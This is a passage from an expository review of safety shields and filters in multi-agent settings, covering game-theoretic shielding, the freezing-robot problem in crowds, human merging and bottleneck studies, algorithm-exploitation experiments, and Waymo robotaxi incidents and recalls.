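An obvious objection is that the shields themselves prescribed cooperation. The Stag Hunt shield's only substantive rule is that catching a hare is unsafe, and the Centipede shield classifies stopping as unsafe. Each game has only two actions, so the agents had nothing left to learn. Chatterji and Acar are open about this, since they define safety broadly enough to include social norms, and they prove that a shield can force any single action in any game. A shield that classified catching the stag as unsafe would have held the agents at 2 points per step just as reliably.

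Shields have been presented as a way to select among equilibria. That describes Stag Hunt well, since both players hunting the stag and both catching hares are equilibria. It fits the public goods game less well. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed coin returns only 0.75 to its owner, so each player always does better by keeping it. The only equilibrium is for neither to contribute, and a shield that makes them contribute overrides it.

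In Stag Hunt, a shield that only prevented harm would have to prevent the penalty for hunting alone. A central shield would forbid the two combinations in which the players choose differently, and they could still learn to hunt together. With separate shields, the designers have to choose one matching pair in advance. If they can rely on the partner having the same shield, they can choose "both hunt", which gives the shield that Chatterji and Acar used. If the partner might do anything, the only safe choice is the hare. The same ban on harm can therefore lead to 5 points per step or to 2, depending on what the designers assume about the partner's behaviour.

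One of Adalat and colleagues' benchmarks comes close to testing this. Two agents have to pick up a food item that neither can lift alone, and the safety rule forbids failed attempts. A shield that must account for anything the partner might do cannot let an agent try to lift it. Here too, agents with certified promises earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields.

Even so, Stag Hunt is an easier case than the merge. Its players do best when both choose the same action, so one rule for everyone solves the problem. At the narrow gap, the two cars have to choose different actions, so a shield would need a priority rule to solve the problem.

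Designers can write such rules into a shield. Adalat and colleagues' railway benchmark counts a deadlocked train as a safety violation, and their warehouse benchmark forbids an empty robot from staying in the way of one carrying a requested shelf. These rules are really about liveness and courtesy. They show that a shield can enforce considerate behavior, provided someone has worked out in advance what that behavior is.

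### Groups in which only some agents have a shield

Automated cars will share the road with drivers who have no shield. Chatterji and Acar studied such mixed groups in a five-player public goods game, varying the number of agents with a shield that made them contribute from zero to five. More shielded agents meant more cooperation and a higher average reward when the average multiplier was between 1 and 5, but a lower average reward when it was 0.5, because every coin they contributed lost half its value. Forcing agents to cooperate therefore helps only if the designer is right that cooperation is beneficial.

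The group's average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose each of the five players has one coin and the multiplier is 1.5. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 1. If only three shielded agents contribute, each player receives 0.9 from the pot, so the shielded agents end up with 0.9 and the two free riders with 1.9. The average rises from 1 to 1.3, but the shielded agents are worse off than if nobody had contributed. They gain only when at least four of the five players contribute.

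Chatterji and Acar also report that shielded agents can make unshielded ones more cooperative. The effect was strongest when all agents used the same neural network, because what the shielded agents learned then directly changed the others' behaviour. In the grid version of Stag Hunt with five agents, shielding two was enough for a clear improvement when all five shared a network. Cars from one manufacturer might share a network like this, but human drivers do not learn through its weights. When the agents had separate networks, the number of stags caught still rose as more agents had shields. However, the figures are totals for the group, so the rise could come entirely from shielded agents hunting with each other.

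The safety proof can also fail in a group where only some agents have shields. Melcer and colleagues state that their separate shields form a protocol, which they assume all agents follow. An agent without a shield may enter the narrow gap at the same time as the agent with the right of way. To be safe with such a partner, a shield has to assume the worst case again, which means waiting at the gap.

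Worst-case shields do not always make an agent passive. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal while an unconstrained adversary tried to catch it. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal with a shield that allowed no risk of capture, but without a shield it kept getting caught and never learned to avoid the adversary. The shield helped because it handled avoidance, so the agent only had to learn the rest of the task. However, this agent could reach its goal by staying out of the adversary's way, which a car at the end of its lane cannot do because it needs space that the other driver also wants.

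## Experiments with people, robots and simulated cars

A robot crossing a busy room needs floor space that people are also using, so it can't just keep out of everyone's way. Many planners forecast where each person will walk, then look for a path that stays clear of all the forecasts. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, such a planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours even though a usable path typically exists. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

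### Why better forecasts do not unfreeze a robot

Uncertainty seems to be the obvious cause. Suppose ten people are in a room of 20 square metres, and the planner's error in predicting each person's position grows by 0.3 metres for each second ahead. Three seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 2.5 square metres. Ten of these circles have a combined area of about 25 square metres, more than the area of the floor.

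Researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts more accurate. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, repeat Trautman's argument that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not be enough. If five people walk side by side towards a robot 0.7 metres wide, with half a metre between neighbours, an exact forecast of where each person would walk if the robot weren't there contains four gaps, all too narrow. The two people nearest the robot would each move over a little as it approached, but the forecast leaves this out.

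It would help to forecast how people will respond to the robot, but their response depends on what the robot does, so the planner cannot finish forecasting before it starts planning. Trautman proposes forecasting and planning at the same time, and treating collision avoidance as a joint task for the robot and the people.

A worst-case safety filter has the same problem in a harsher form if its behavioural assumptions don't let it count on people making room.

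### The cafeteria trial

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Their robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while five to thirty people got lunch. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, but nobody told the diners how to behave. People in a crowd hardly noticed the first version because it was so low, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs using five ways of steering.

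The non-cooperative planner forecast each person's path separately and then planned around the forecasts. Two cooperative planners worked out the people's paths and the robot's together. The simpler one assumed that each person had a single known destination, while the other allowed for several possible ones. A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal and changed only its speed. Finally, human operators steered the robot by remote control.

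The cooperative planners start from the paths that each person and the robot would probably take alone. For every pair and every moment, they multiply the probability of a combination of paths by

$$1-\alpha\, e^{-d/2h^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the planner discourages closeness, and $h$ sets how far the effect reaches. The robot then takes the next step of its own path in the most probable combination. In that combination the people usually shift a little as well, so gaps that are slightly too narrow become usable.

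A test operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures below are for emergency stops, not injuries. The last column is recalculated from their counts at each crowd density.

| Steering | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe if the crowds had been those the non-cooperative planner met |
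|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Human operators | 85 | 0% | 0% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the cooperative planner happened to make a larger share of its runs in thin crowds. In equally dense crowds, the ratio would be about two. This estimate is rough, because the cooperative planner made only five runs in the densest crowds, all of them unsafe.

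The non-cooperative planner often failed by creeping along the walls. Its forecasts left no room in the middle, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to follow a wall without coming too close to it. A planner that is too cautious about people can evidently be less safe if no lower layer enforces a limit.

The cooperative planner had no formal guarantee. The factor in its formula makes close encounters improbable but doesn't forbid them, and the planner had no fallback that a monitor had checked in advance. Its good results depended on people making room, and the operator had to intervene in about one run in five.

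The reactive planner was the most like a safety filter. Every tenth of a second it checked speeds from zero to 0.3 metres per second, predicted where people would be in half a second (the time the robot needs to stop), and rejected any speed with too high a risk of collision. It was always safe by design, but it never got through a crowd with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. If the crowd was denser than that at the start, the robot waited until enough people had left. The best cooperative planner was almost as quick as the human operators at most densities.

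The safety rule may not have caused all of this waiting, because the researchers had deliberately kept the reactive planner simple and it could not steer around anybody. None of the five methods combined a hard safety rule with a planner that expected cooperation. Testing that combination would show how much the rule itself holds a robot back.

Trautman and colleagues also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a well-known method that assumes all agents choose their velocities by the same rule. They left it out of the main trial because it behaved erratically with noisy measurements and did not respond even to a single person walking straight at the robot. They attribute this partly to people not following the rule. The speed rule for robots at doorways has the same problem.

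The robots' movement also served as a signal. When a collision was imminent, the cooperative robot stopped moving forward but kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. The reactive robot stopped completely, and a person can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting or switched off. One diner worked out what the turning meant and moved around with the robot, always staying right in front of it, in what the researchers called the "robot dance".

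### Misjudging how much room people will make

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes freezing as the extreme case of a wider problem. Robots can become much less efficient even at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, which leave plenty of free floor. The paper attributes this to a wrong estimate of people's flexibility, meaning their willingness to depart from their preferred path.

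The paper's example is a doorway just wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass each other. A planner that forecasts the pedestrian's path before choosing the robot's predicts that the pedestrian will walk through the middle, so the robot dodges out of the way. A planner that works out both paths together does better in principle, but it can go wrong if it assumes the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in the open room. It then predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and dart through, and it plans an equally abrupt dash for the robot. The two keep to their own sides and walk through together only when the planner lets both agents' flexibility change as they approach the door.

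Sun and colleagues tested this explanation on a computer, without human participants, so it fits the cafeteria results but adds no further evidence for them. It still matters for strict envelopes, because most safety proofs use one behavioural assumption for a whole encounter, such as a fixed limit on how hard somebody may accelerate. If people do become more accommodating at a doorway, a fixed assumption will be too pessimistic where space is short.

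However, their solution only requires the two paths to be safe on average over everything the robot and the pedestrian might do, which is much weaker than a formal guarantee.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach and has the robot avoid situations in which it would need people to cooperate by yielding. The robot identifies which pedestrians are likely to block it, predicts where they will be shortly, and draws a boundary around those positions. If it is heading into that area and would come uncomfortably close to somebody, it turns away by the smallest sufficient angle, passing behind people where it can.

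In a simulated test, one pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot froze in every run with three other methods and in none with Frozone. When the pedestrian started from 4 metres, the robot still froze in 81 to 100 percent of runs with the other three methods.

The results with several pedestrians were less impressive. With Frozone, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60 percent of runs along a corridor with 15 people, compared with 40 percent for the best alternative. Among five people moving at random, Frozone also succeeded in 60 percent of runs, but one alternative succeeded in 70 percent. Above one person per square metre, the robot stops using Frozone's detours and relies on a learned policy for avoiding collisions. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

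A detour also requires free space, so Frozone suits the robot in a lobby much better than the car at the end of its lane, which has a barrier on one side and the traffic it has to join on the other.

### How two drivers settle a merge

To study how people negotiate a merge, researchers need two drivers who can respond to each other. In many earlier experiments, a program or a recording controlled one of the cars. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) put two people in the same simulation. Nine pairs took part, and the participants' average age was 25. The two people in each pair sat on either side of a divider, wearing noise-cancelling headphones, and each saw both cars from above on a monitor.

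Each trial began in a tunnel, where the participants could watch the cars but not control them. They then had 50 metres of road before the two lanes became one. They could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither had the right of way. Their instructions were to keep the initial speed but avoid a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed. In every trial the cars would have collided if neither driver had acted. After a crash, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, slightly longer than the 16 seconds that a trial took.

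The researchers varied the cars' speeds and how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. Nine pairs each completed all eleven combinations ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

These starting conditions mostly decided who went first. In five of the ten combinations that gave the cars unequal starts, the same car went first in every crash-free trial with every pair, and in a sixth there was one exception. Siebinga and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a driver due to arrive 4 metres ahead at equal speed goes first about 99 percent of the time. If both cars are due at the same moment but one is 0.8 metres per second faster, the faster car goes first only about 6 percent of the time in the model. The faster car started further back, so it was still behind when the drivers took control.

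Personality therefore mattered less than one might expect. Siebinga and colleagues warn against labelling drivers in traffic recordings as rude or courteous without checking where the cars were when the encounter began.

The drivers communicated through their first movements. In most merges without a crash, one driver accelerated and the other braked as soon as they had control, so they must have formed compatible expectations while watching in the tunnel. After that, they held the pedal steady until something prompted them to switch to another steady position, rather than continually recalculating the best response. This is a problem for planners that predict people by assuming continuous optimisation, as many game-theoretic ones do.

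*Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) models this behaviour. Each simulated driver has a plan, watches the other car to guess the other driver's plan, and changes their own plan only when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. The model reproduces who goes first, how much room the cars leave, and the misunderstandings that occur when both drivers start with the same move.

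If a lead of a few metres decides who goes first, a car with a safety envelope can negotiate by adjusting its speed early, long before its filter would intervene. But a formal model may require a much larger lead than the one that persuades another driver. In the simulator, where the cars drove at roughly 10 metres per second, a lead of 4 metres from front bumper to front bumper was usually enough for the other driver to accept second place. The cars were 4.5 metres long, so that lead left no clear gap between them. At that speed, RSS with the original values from the worked merge requires a clear gap of 23 metres to the human driver behind, so an automated car would still have needed the driver to fall back by about 23 metres.

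The experiment is also simpler than a real merge, which probably made the outcomes more regular. Participants saw the merge from above, which makes speed easier to judge, and each merged 110 times with the same partner, so they could learn that partner's habits.

### One hundred encounters on a narrow street

Traffic recordings don't have those drawbacks, because the drivers don't know each other and really could crash. Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, analysed videos of 100 encounters in Braunschweig, Germany. Wider pavements there narrow the road by almost 2 metres, the speed limit is 30 kilometres an hour, and neither direction has priority. The site is much like the narrow gap in the game of chicken.

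The drivers negotiated almost entirely by moving their cars. Of the 838 signals the researchers coded, five were hand gestures. Three of those came after the cars had passed and were probably thanks. Nobody used a turn signal or flashed their headlights. *Interaction at the Bottleneck*, an earlier observational study of traffic, also found that drivers relied almost exclusively on movement.

In 89 percent of the encounters where anyone changed their behaviour, the first change was a concession (slowing down or pulling to the side). In 77 percent, the driver who made the first change passed second. Of the drivers who passed first, 42 percent drove straight on at a constant speed, and another 21 percent slowed down and then accelerated again.

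In an experiment on narrow passages and unregulated T-junctions, Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues found that drivers continued when the other car behaved defensively and stopped when it behaved offensively.

A safety envelope leaves a car free to do most of this. The car can always slow down or pull over. It can also drive on at a constant speed until the distance to the narrow part is just enough to stop in. At 30 kilometres an hour, that distance is about 10 metres for an automated car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². In 82 percent of the Braunschweig encounters where somebody changed behaviour, the first change came when that driver was still 20 to 30 metres away, so the other driver will often have conceded before the automated car's filter has to brake.

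The envelope would matter in the remaining cases, where both cars get close and neither has conceded. It would also matter if the designers set a larger margin. With a response time of one second and braking at 4 m/s², the car would have to start braking 17 metres out, leaving it much less time to see what the other driver does.

One result suggests that automated cars should not copy a single rule for who goes first. In 60 percent of encounters, the driver who arrived second went first, whereas earlier research had found that the first to arrive usually did. Schuler and colleagues suspect that the cause was a side road just north of the narrow part, where drivers coming from the north may have slowed down to check for traffic from the right. Oncoming drivers probably took this as an offer to yield. An automated car that slows down because its filter requires it might be misread in the same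 way.

### A barrier function against human players

Unlike the studies so far, *Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Li, Cassandras and Xiao, 2023) includes a formal safety envelope, which it applies to a simulated merge with people. An automated car is stuck behind a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and is trying to move into the faster lane, either ahead of a human driver or behind. A second automated car in that lane cooperates with it.

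A control barrier function keeps other cars outside an ellipse around the automated one. The controller has no model of how the human drives, so it estimates the human car's motion from measurements and assumes the estimate is off by no more than a set amount. It then chooses an action that is safe for every error up to that amount. As soon as the measured error reaches that amount, the controller updates its estimate and computes a new action. Versions that recomputed every 0.05 seconds broke the safety limit at times, in one case even though the controller had a model of how the human car moved.

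Human players controlled the other car through a computer interface and acted out one of three driving styles, ten times each:

| Style the player acted out | Automated car merged ahead | Merged behind | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 | 10 | 3.4 s |
| Conservative | 10 | 0 | 3.8 s |
| Hesitant | 5 | 5 | 8.8 s |

The safety limit held in all 30 runs. The interaction ended about as quickly with an aggressive player as with a conservative one, and slightly sooner on average. The hesitant player, who kept speeding up and slowing down, more than doubled the time and energy used. For this controller, the other driver's consistency mattered more than their politeness.

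In these runs, the car with a barrier function went ahead of the conservative player every time, without any explicit model of negotiation, so such a car doesn't always have to go last. The filter's limits loosened as the other car fell back, which let the planner move the car ahead.

However, the envelope was small. Lengthwise, the ellipse extends 0.6 seconds of driving from the centre of the car, or 18 metres at 30 metres per second. The worked example of a merge under RSS needed 103 metres behind the car, because it had to allow for an emergency stop straight after merging. Some of the speed in these results therefore comes from a weaker safety requirement. The players were also acting, and a person told to be hesitant may well be more erratic than a driver who really is unsure. The paper doesn't report how many players there were.

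### Giving human drivers a safety filter

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) left the planning to people, which came close to keeping the planner the same while changing only the safety system. They recruited 300 participants online, in 150 pairs, to steer small robotic cars by remote control. The two cars faced each other on a single-lane road through a model landscape. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75 percent. Drivers earned more the sooner they reached the far end, up to $1.50 a round, and each pair played ten rounds.

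Some pairs of drivers had no assistance. Some had automatic braking, which stopped the car once at a fixed distance from an obstacle and then let the driver continue. Others had automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road in opposite directions at the last moment, and the rest had both systems. Participants knew what both cars would do.

When drivers had no assistance and could not send messages, exactly one of them gave way in 34.6 percent of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 percent, probably because it gave people time to work out who would give way. Automatic steering cut it to 4.7 percent, as almost everyone drove straight at the other car and relied on the system to swerve.

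Half the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". These pairs took turns giving way in 24.7 percent of rounds without assistance and in 32 percent with automatic braking. With automatic steering, no pair ever took turns. When the researchers switched automatic steering off after five rounds, people still did not give way noticeably more often.

The drivers with automatic steering stopped negotiating, yet they reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those without assistance and earned more than any other group, including the pairs who had learned to take turns. They no longer needed to negotiate, because the small road had room on both sides and both drivers could swerve at once with little loss.

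The results for the group with both systems are more worrying. Their cars stopped, slowed down and only then swerved, so drivers earned much less when they drove straight at each other and would have earned the most by taking turns. They took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, with or without messages, and arrived later than drivers without assistance.

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference between braking and steering to whether a system supports people's decisions or replaces them. The payoffs suggest a more mechanical explanation for much of that difference. A filter changes the negotiation by changing what happens if nobody yields. If both agents can then pass each other with little delay, they no longer need to agree, but if both lose a lot of time, they still need to agree and may have lost the habit. Results from the combined system suggest that people do not always notice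 which situation they are in.

### Do people exploit machines that yield?

Game theory predicts that people will push in front of any car they know will yield. In an experiment by Shirado and colleagues, drivers knew that the other car would brake by itself, yet more of them gave way than without automatic braking. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since the system stopped the other car just once and its driver could then drive on.

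Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested this more directly, with money instead of cars. In nine experiments, people played economic games once each, either with an anonymous person or with an AI program. One game was chicken. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points. If only one did, that player got 20 and the other got 100, and if neither did, both got nothing. A hundred points were worth two dollars.

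People cooperated with a human partner 69 percent of the time and with the AI 56 percent of the time. Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because 67 percent predicted that the human would cooperate and 70 percent predicted that the AI would. Participants thought the AI would be kind, but they were more willing to take advantage of it than of a human.

The gap exists but is much smaller than the theory predicts. With these payoffs, a purely selfish player should refuse to cooperate whenever the partner's chance of cooperating is above 40 percent. Most players thought their partner would cooperate, but more than half of them still cooperated, even when their partner was a program.

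The program in the chicken experiment copied the choices of earlier human players and did not always yield, so the experiment doesn't test a partner that is guaranteed to yield. The Trust game is a better comparison, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated and can safely take everything. In that position, 25 percent of players exploited a human partner and 66 percent exploited the AI. In another game, where the partner could only have cooperated out of kindness, the figures were 57 and 78 percent. Players also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI.

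| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

The difference in the Stag Hunt was small enough to be chance. In that game, a player who expects the other to cooperate gains nothing by refusing to. People evidently do not mistreat machines for its own sake, and they cooperate when it benefits them.

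The result in the Chicken game was also less robust than the others. Karpus and colleagues repeated the game with new descriptions of the AI, in one case telling players that it earned money for an institution. More people cooperated than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater general caution, perhaps because of the pandemic. In the Trust game, players exploited the AI in the repeat experiments too.

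How far this carries over to a merge may depend on whether the car has a passenger. Refusing to let an empty car in resembles the Trust game, because the machine has visibly given way and the driver can profit from it. If the car has a passenger, a person loses the time. Karpus and colleagues did not test a case where exploiting the AI would harm a particular person. One member of the team told Amsterdam Drone Week, a drone-industry event, that people in the team's virtual-reality experiments slowed down more for a human-driven car, but those experiments were still under way.

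### What people do when a crash costs nothing

Participants in these experiments crashed often. In the merging simulator, there were 28 collisions in 990 trials. At that rate, a driver who faced two such conflicts a day would crash about every 18 days. The unassisted robotic cars collided in 10.7 percent of rounds when the drivers could not send messages.

That is to be expected if people lose only 20 seconds or part of a small bonus when they crash. Soni and Fox's pedestrians also risked little by crossing in front of a very slow vehicle. So we can't learn much from experiments like these about how often people would take risks on a road.

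Low-stakes experiments can't be trusted even to compare a human driver with a machine that yields, although the stakes are equally low in both cases. The game of chicken shows why. Suppose going first gains 1 point and human drivers fail to yield in one encounter out of 20. If a crash loses 10 points, pushing in front of a human gains 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points on average, so people will do it to humans and machines alike. If a crash loses 100 points, pushing in front of a human loses about 4 points on average, while pushing in front of a machine that always yields still gains 1. The low-stakes experiment would therefore miss a large difference in behaviour that would appear on a high-stakes road.

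A null result from a harmless simulator is poor evidence that people won't exploit a guarantee, because the guarantee matters by removing fear and people in the simulator had little to fear. Money games avoid part of this problem because they measure greed and guilt. They can show that people feel freer to take advantage of a program, but not how many drivers will do so at 100 kilometres an hour.

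Findings about timing and signals depend less on the stakes. Drivers in the merging simulator and on the street in Braunschweig both settled who went first through small, early changes of speed, although only the drivers in Braunschweig could get hurt. The cafeteria results are also fairly safe from this objection, because the diners really had somewhere to go and would have had little to fear from such a slow robot outside the experiment either. However, their willingness to make room for a slow robot in a sun hat may not extend to a two-tonne car, and the operator walking a few metres behind the robot may have made them more careful than usual.

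## What happens with robotaxis on public roads

People near a robotaxi have a reason to be careful that participants in a simulator lack, because a collision could kill someone. In most other ways, public roads provide worse evidence than simulators. Companies publish little about their planners, and outsiders cannot change one part of a car's software while holding the rest fixed. When a robotaxi waits too long at a junction, its envelope may have blocked it from going, its model of other drivers may be wrong, or its planner may never have proposed going. It may also be waiting for a remote employee to answer a question. An observer on the street cannot tell these causes apart, so a car's hesitation does not prove that a formal envelope stopped it.

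Most of the recent evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It comes largely from videos by passengers and passers-by, and from the recall reports Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Both sources are selective. People film a robotaxi when it does something odd, and recalls are for safety defects, so a car that only holds up traffic is unlikely to lead to one. This makes it hard to compare how often robotaxis are too timid with how often they are too bold.

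### Cars that stop in the road

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they examined the sequences in depth rather than surveying broadly. Their material can therefore show how an encounter goes wrong, but not how often.

The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, Brown's article about this research, says that the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. This can create a bigger problem, partly because of how other people interpret the stop. A republished version, *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024), explains that road users make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests through the way they move. A car that stops because its software is unsure appears to offer to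 yield, as some drivers in Braunschweig probably did when they slowed down near a side road. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that people show their intentions by varying their speed, and that computers still struggle with this.

Stopping is a sensible fallback for a safety filter if its proof covers only collisions. But a car stopped in a junction can cause other harm, such as blocking an ambulance.

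Some of these stops have lasted a long time. In January 2023, six cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reproduces a post about the incident, in which the writer said people didn't know what to do. In a video posted in May 2026, a woman sat behind two motionless Waymos through ten green lights before she called emergency services. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* puts her wait at 50 minutes. Those two cars had a green light and apparently needed nobody to make room for them, so a software fault or a lost connection would explain the stop at least as well as a failed negotiation.

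MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* describes a standoff between three Waymos in December 2025. The standoff resembles the deadlocks that Grover and colleagues studied, except that their robots kept a safe distance and two of these cars appeared to be touching. If they did touch, something other than an overly strict envelope must have gone wrong first.

### The queue behind the dark traffic lights

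On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights at major junctions went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests, rather than to a safety rule that demanded too much room. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks for confirmation before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for answers in streets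 that were already jammed.

A modest overload can cause long delays. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the latest would wait half an hour. The same staff would handle an ordinary day with 5 requests a minute without noticeable delay.

The confirmation check resembles a safety filter because it makes the car wait until somebody approves the planner's action, but Waymo doesn't describe any proof behind it. The delay came from the numbers of staff and requests, so a more permissive envelope would not have shortened the queue.

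Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If all the blocked cars belonged to one company, it could in principle have coordinated them centrally, as Rostomyan and colleagues do with warehouse robots.

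Waymo paused its service and instructed its cars to pull over. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively".

### Waymo's change towards assertiveness

Even before the power cut, Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, puts it in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He says that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand its service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

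Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, and until recently she would not take a Waymo downtown. She now finds that Waymos manoeuvre as well as Uber drivers, according to an article excerpt on the website Human Progress.

If software updates produced this improvement, the car's brakes and sensors had not been limiting it. But a passenger cannot tell whether engineers loosened the safety limits, changed the assumptions about other drivers, or only improved the planner.

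A man named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

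Neither movement necessarily breaks a safety envelope. Schreiber had already passed the front of the car, and the car that Riggs saw may have been able to stop almost at once. At 1 metre per second, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 60 centimetres. It can therefore move in a way that looks impatient and still yield to a pedestrian who is further away than that.

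MotorBiscuit links the three-car standoff to the more assertive software. The standoff came after the change, but that is weak evidence that the change caused it.

### Moving off too early beside school buses

A better documented fault appeared in September 2025, when some Waymos stopped or slowed down for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

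Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

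The feature at fault was therefore meant to be considerate. The car gave way to a request that nobody had made.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and pointed out that the system for detecting and avoiding people had worked normally throughout. A safety filter against collisions might well have allowed these cars to proceed, since the road past a stopped bus is often clear. The law makes drivers wait partly to protect children who are not yet visible. The RSS rule about taking extra care where the view is blocked might have slowed the cars, but it would not have made them wait for the lights to stop flashing.

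Waymo updated its system so that it no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Every affected car had the update by November 17, 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo had installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

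### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Within a year, its cars had driven into closed lanes at least 24 times. Waymo described the first 13 of these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other 11 led to a second recall (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026; Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

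| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Stopped freeway driving, updated the software from June 16, began to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | – | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Highway 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after a state ban |

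In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs because the software did not recognise the signs. The seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have either wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the work zone.

If the first reason is correct, the cars drove into one danger while avoiding another. A planner designed mainly to keep the car away from other vehicles could easily cause this, because a lane behind a row of cones is often the emptiest on the road and the planner would rate it as the safest.

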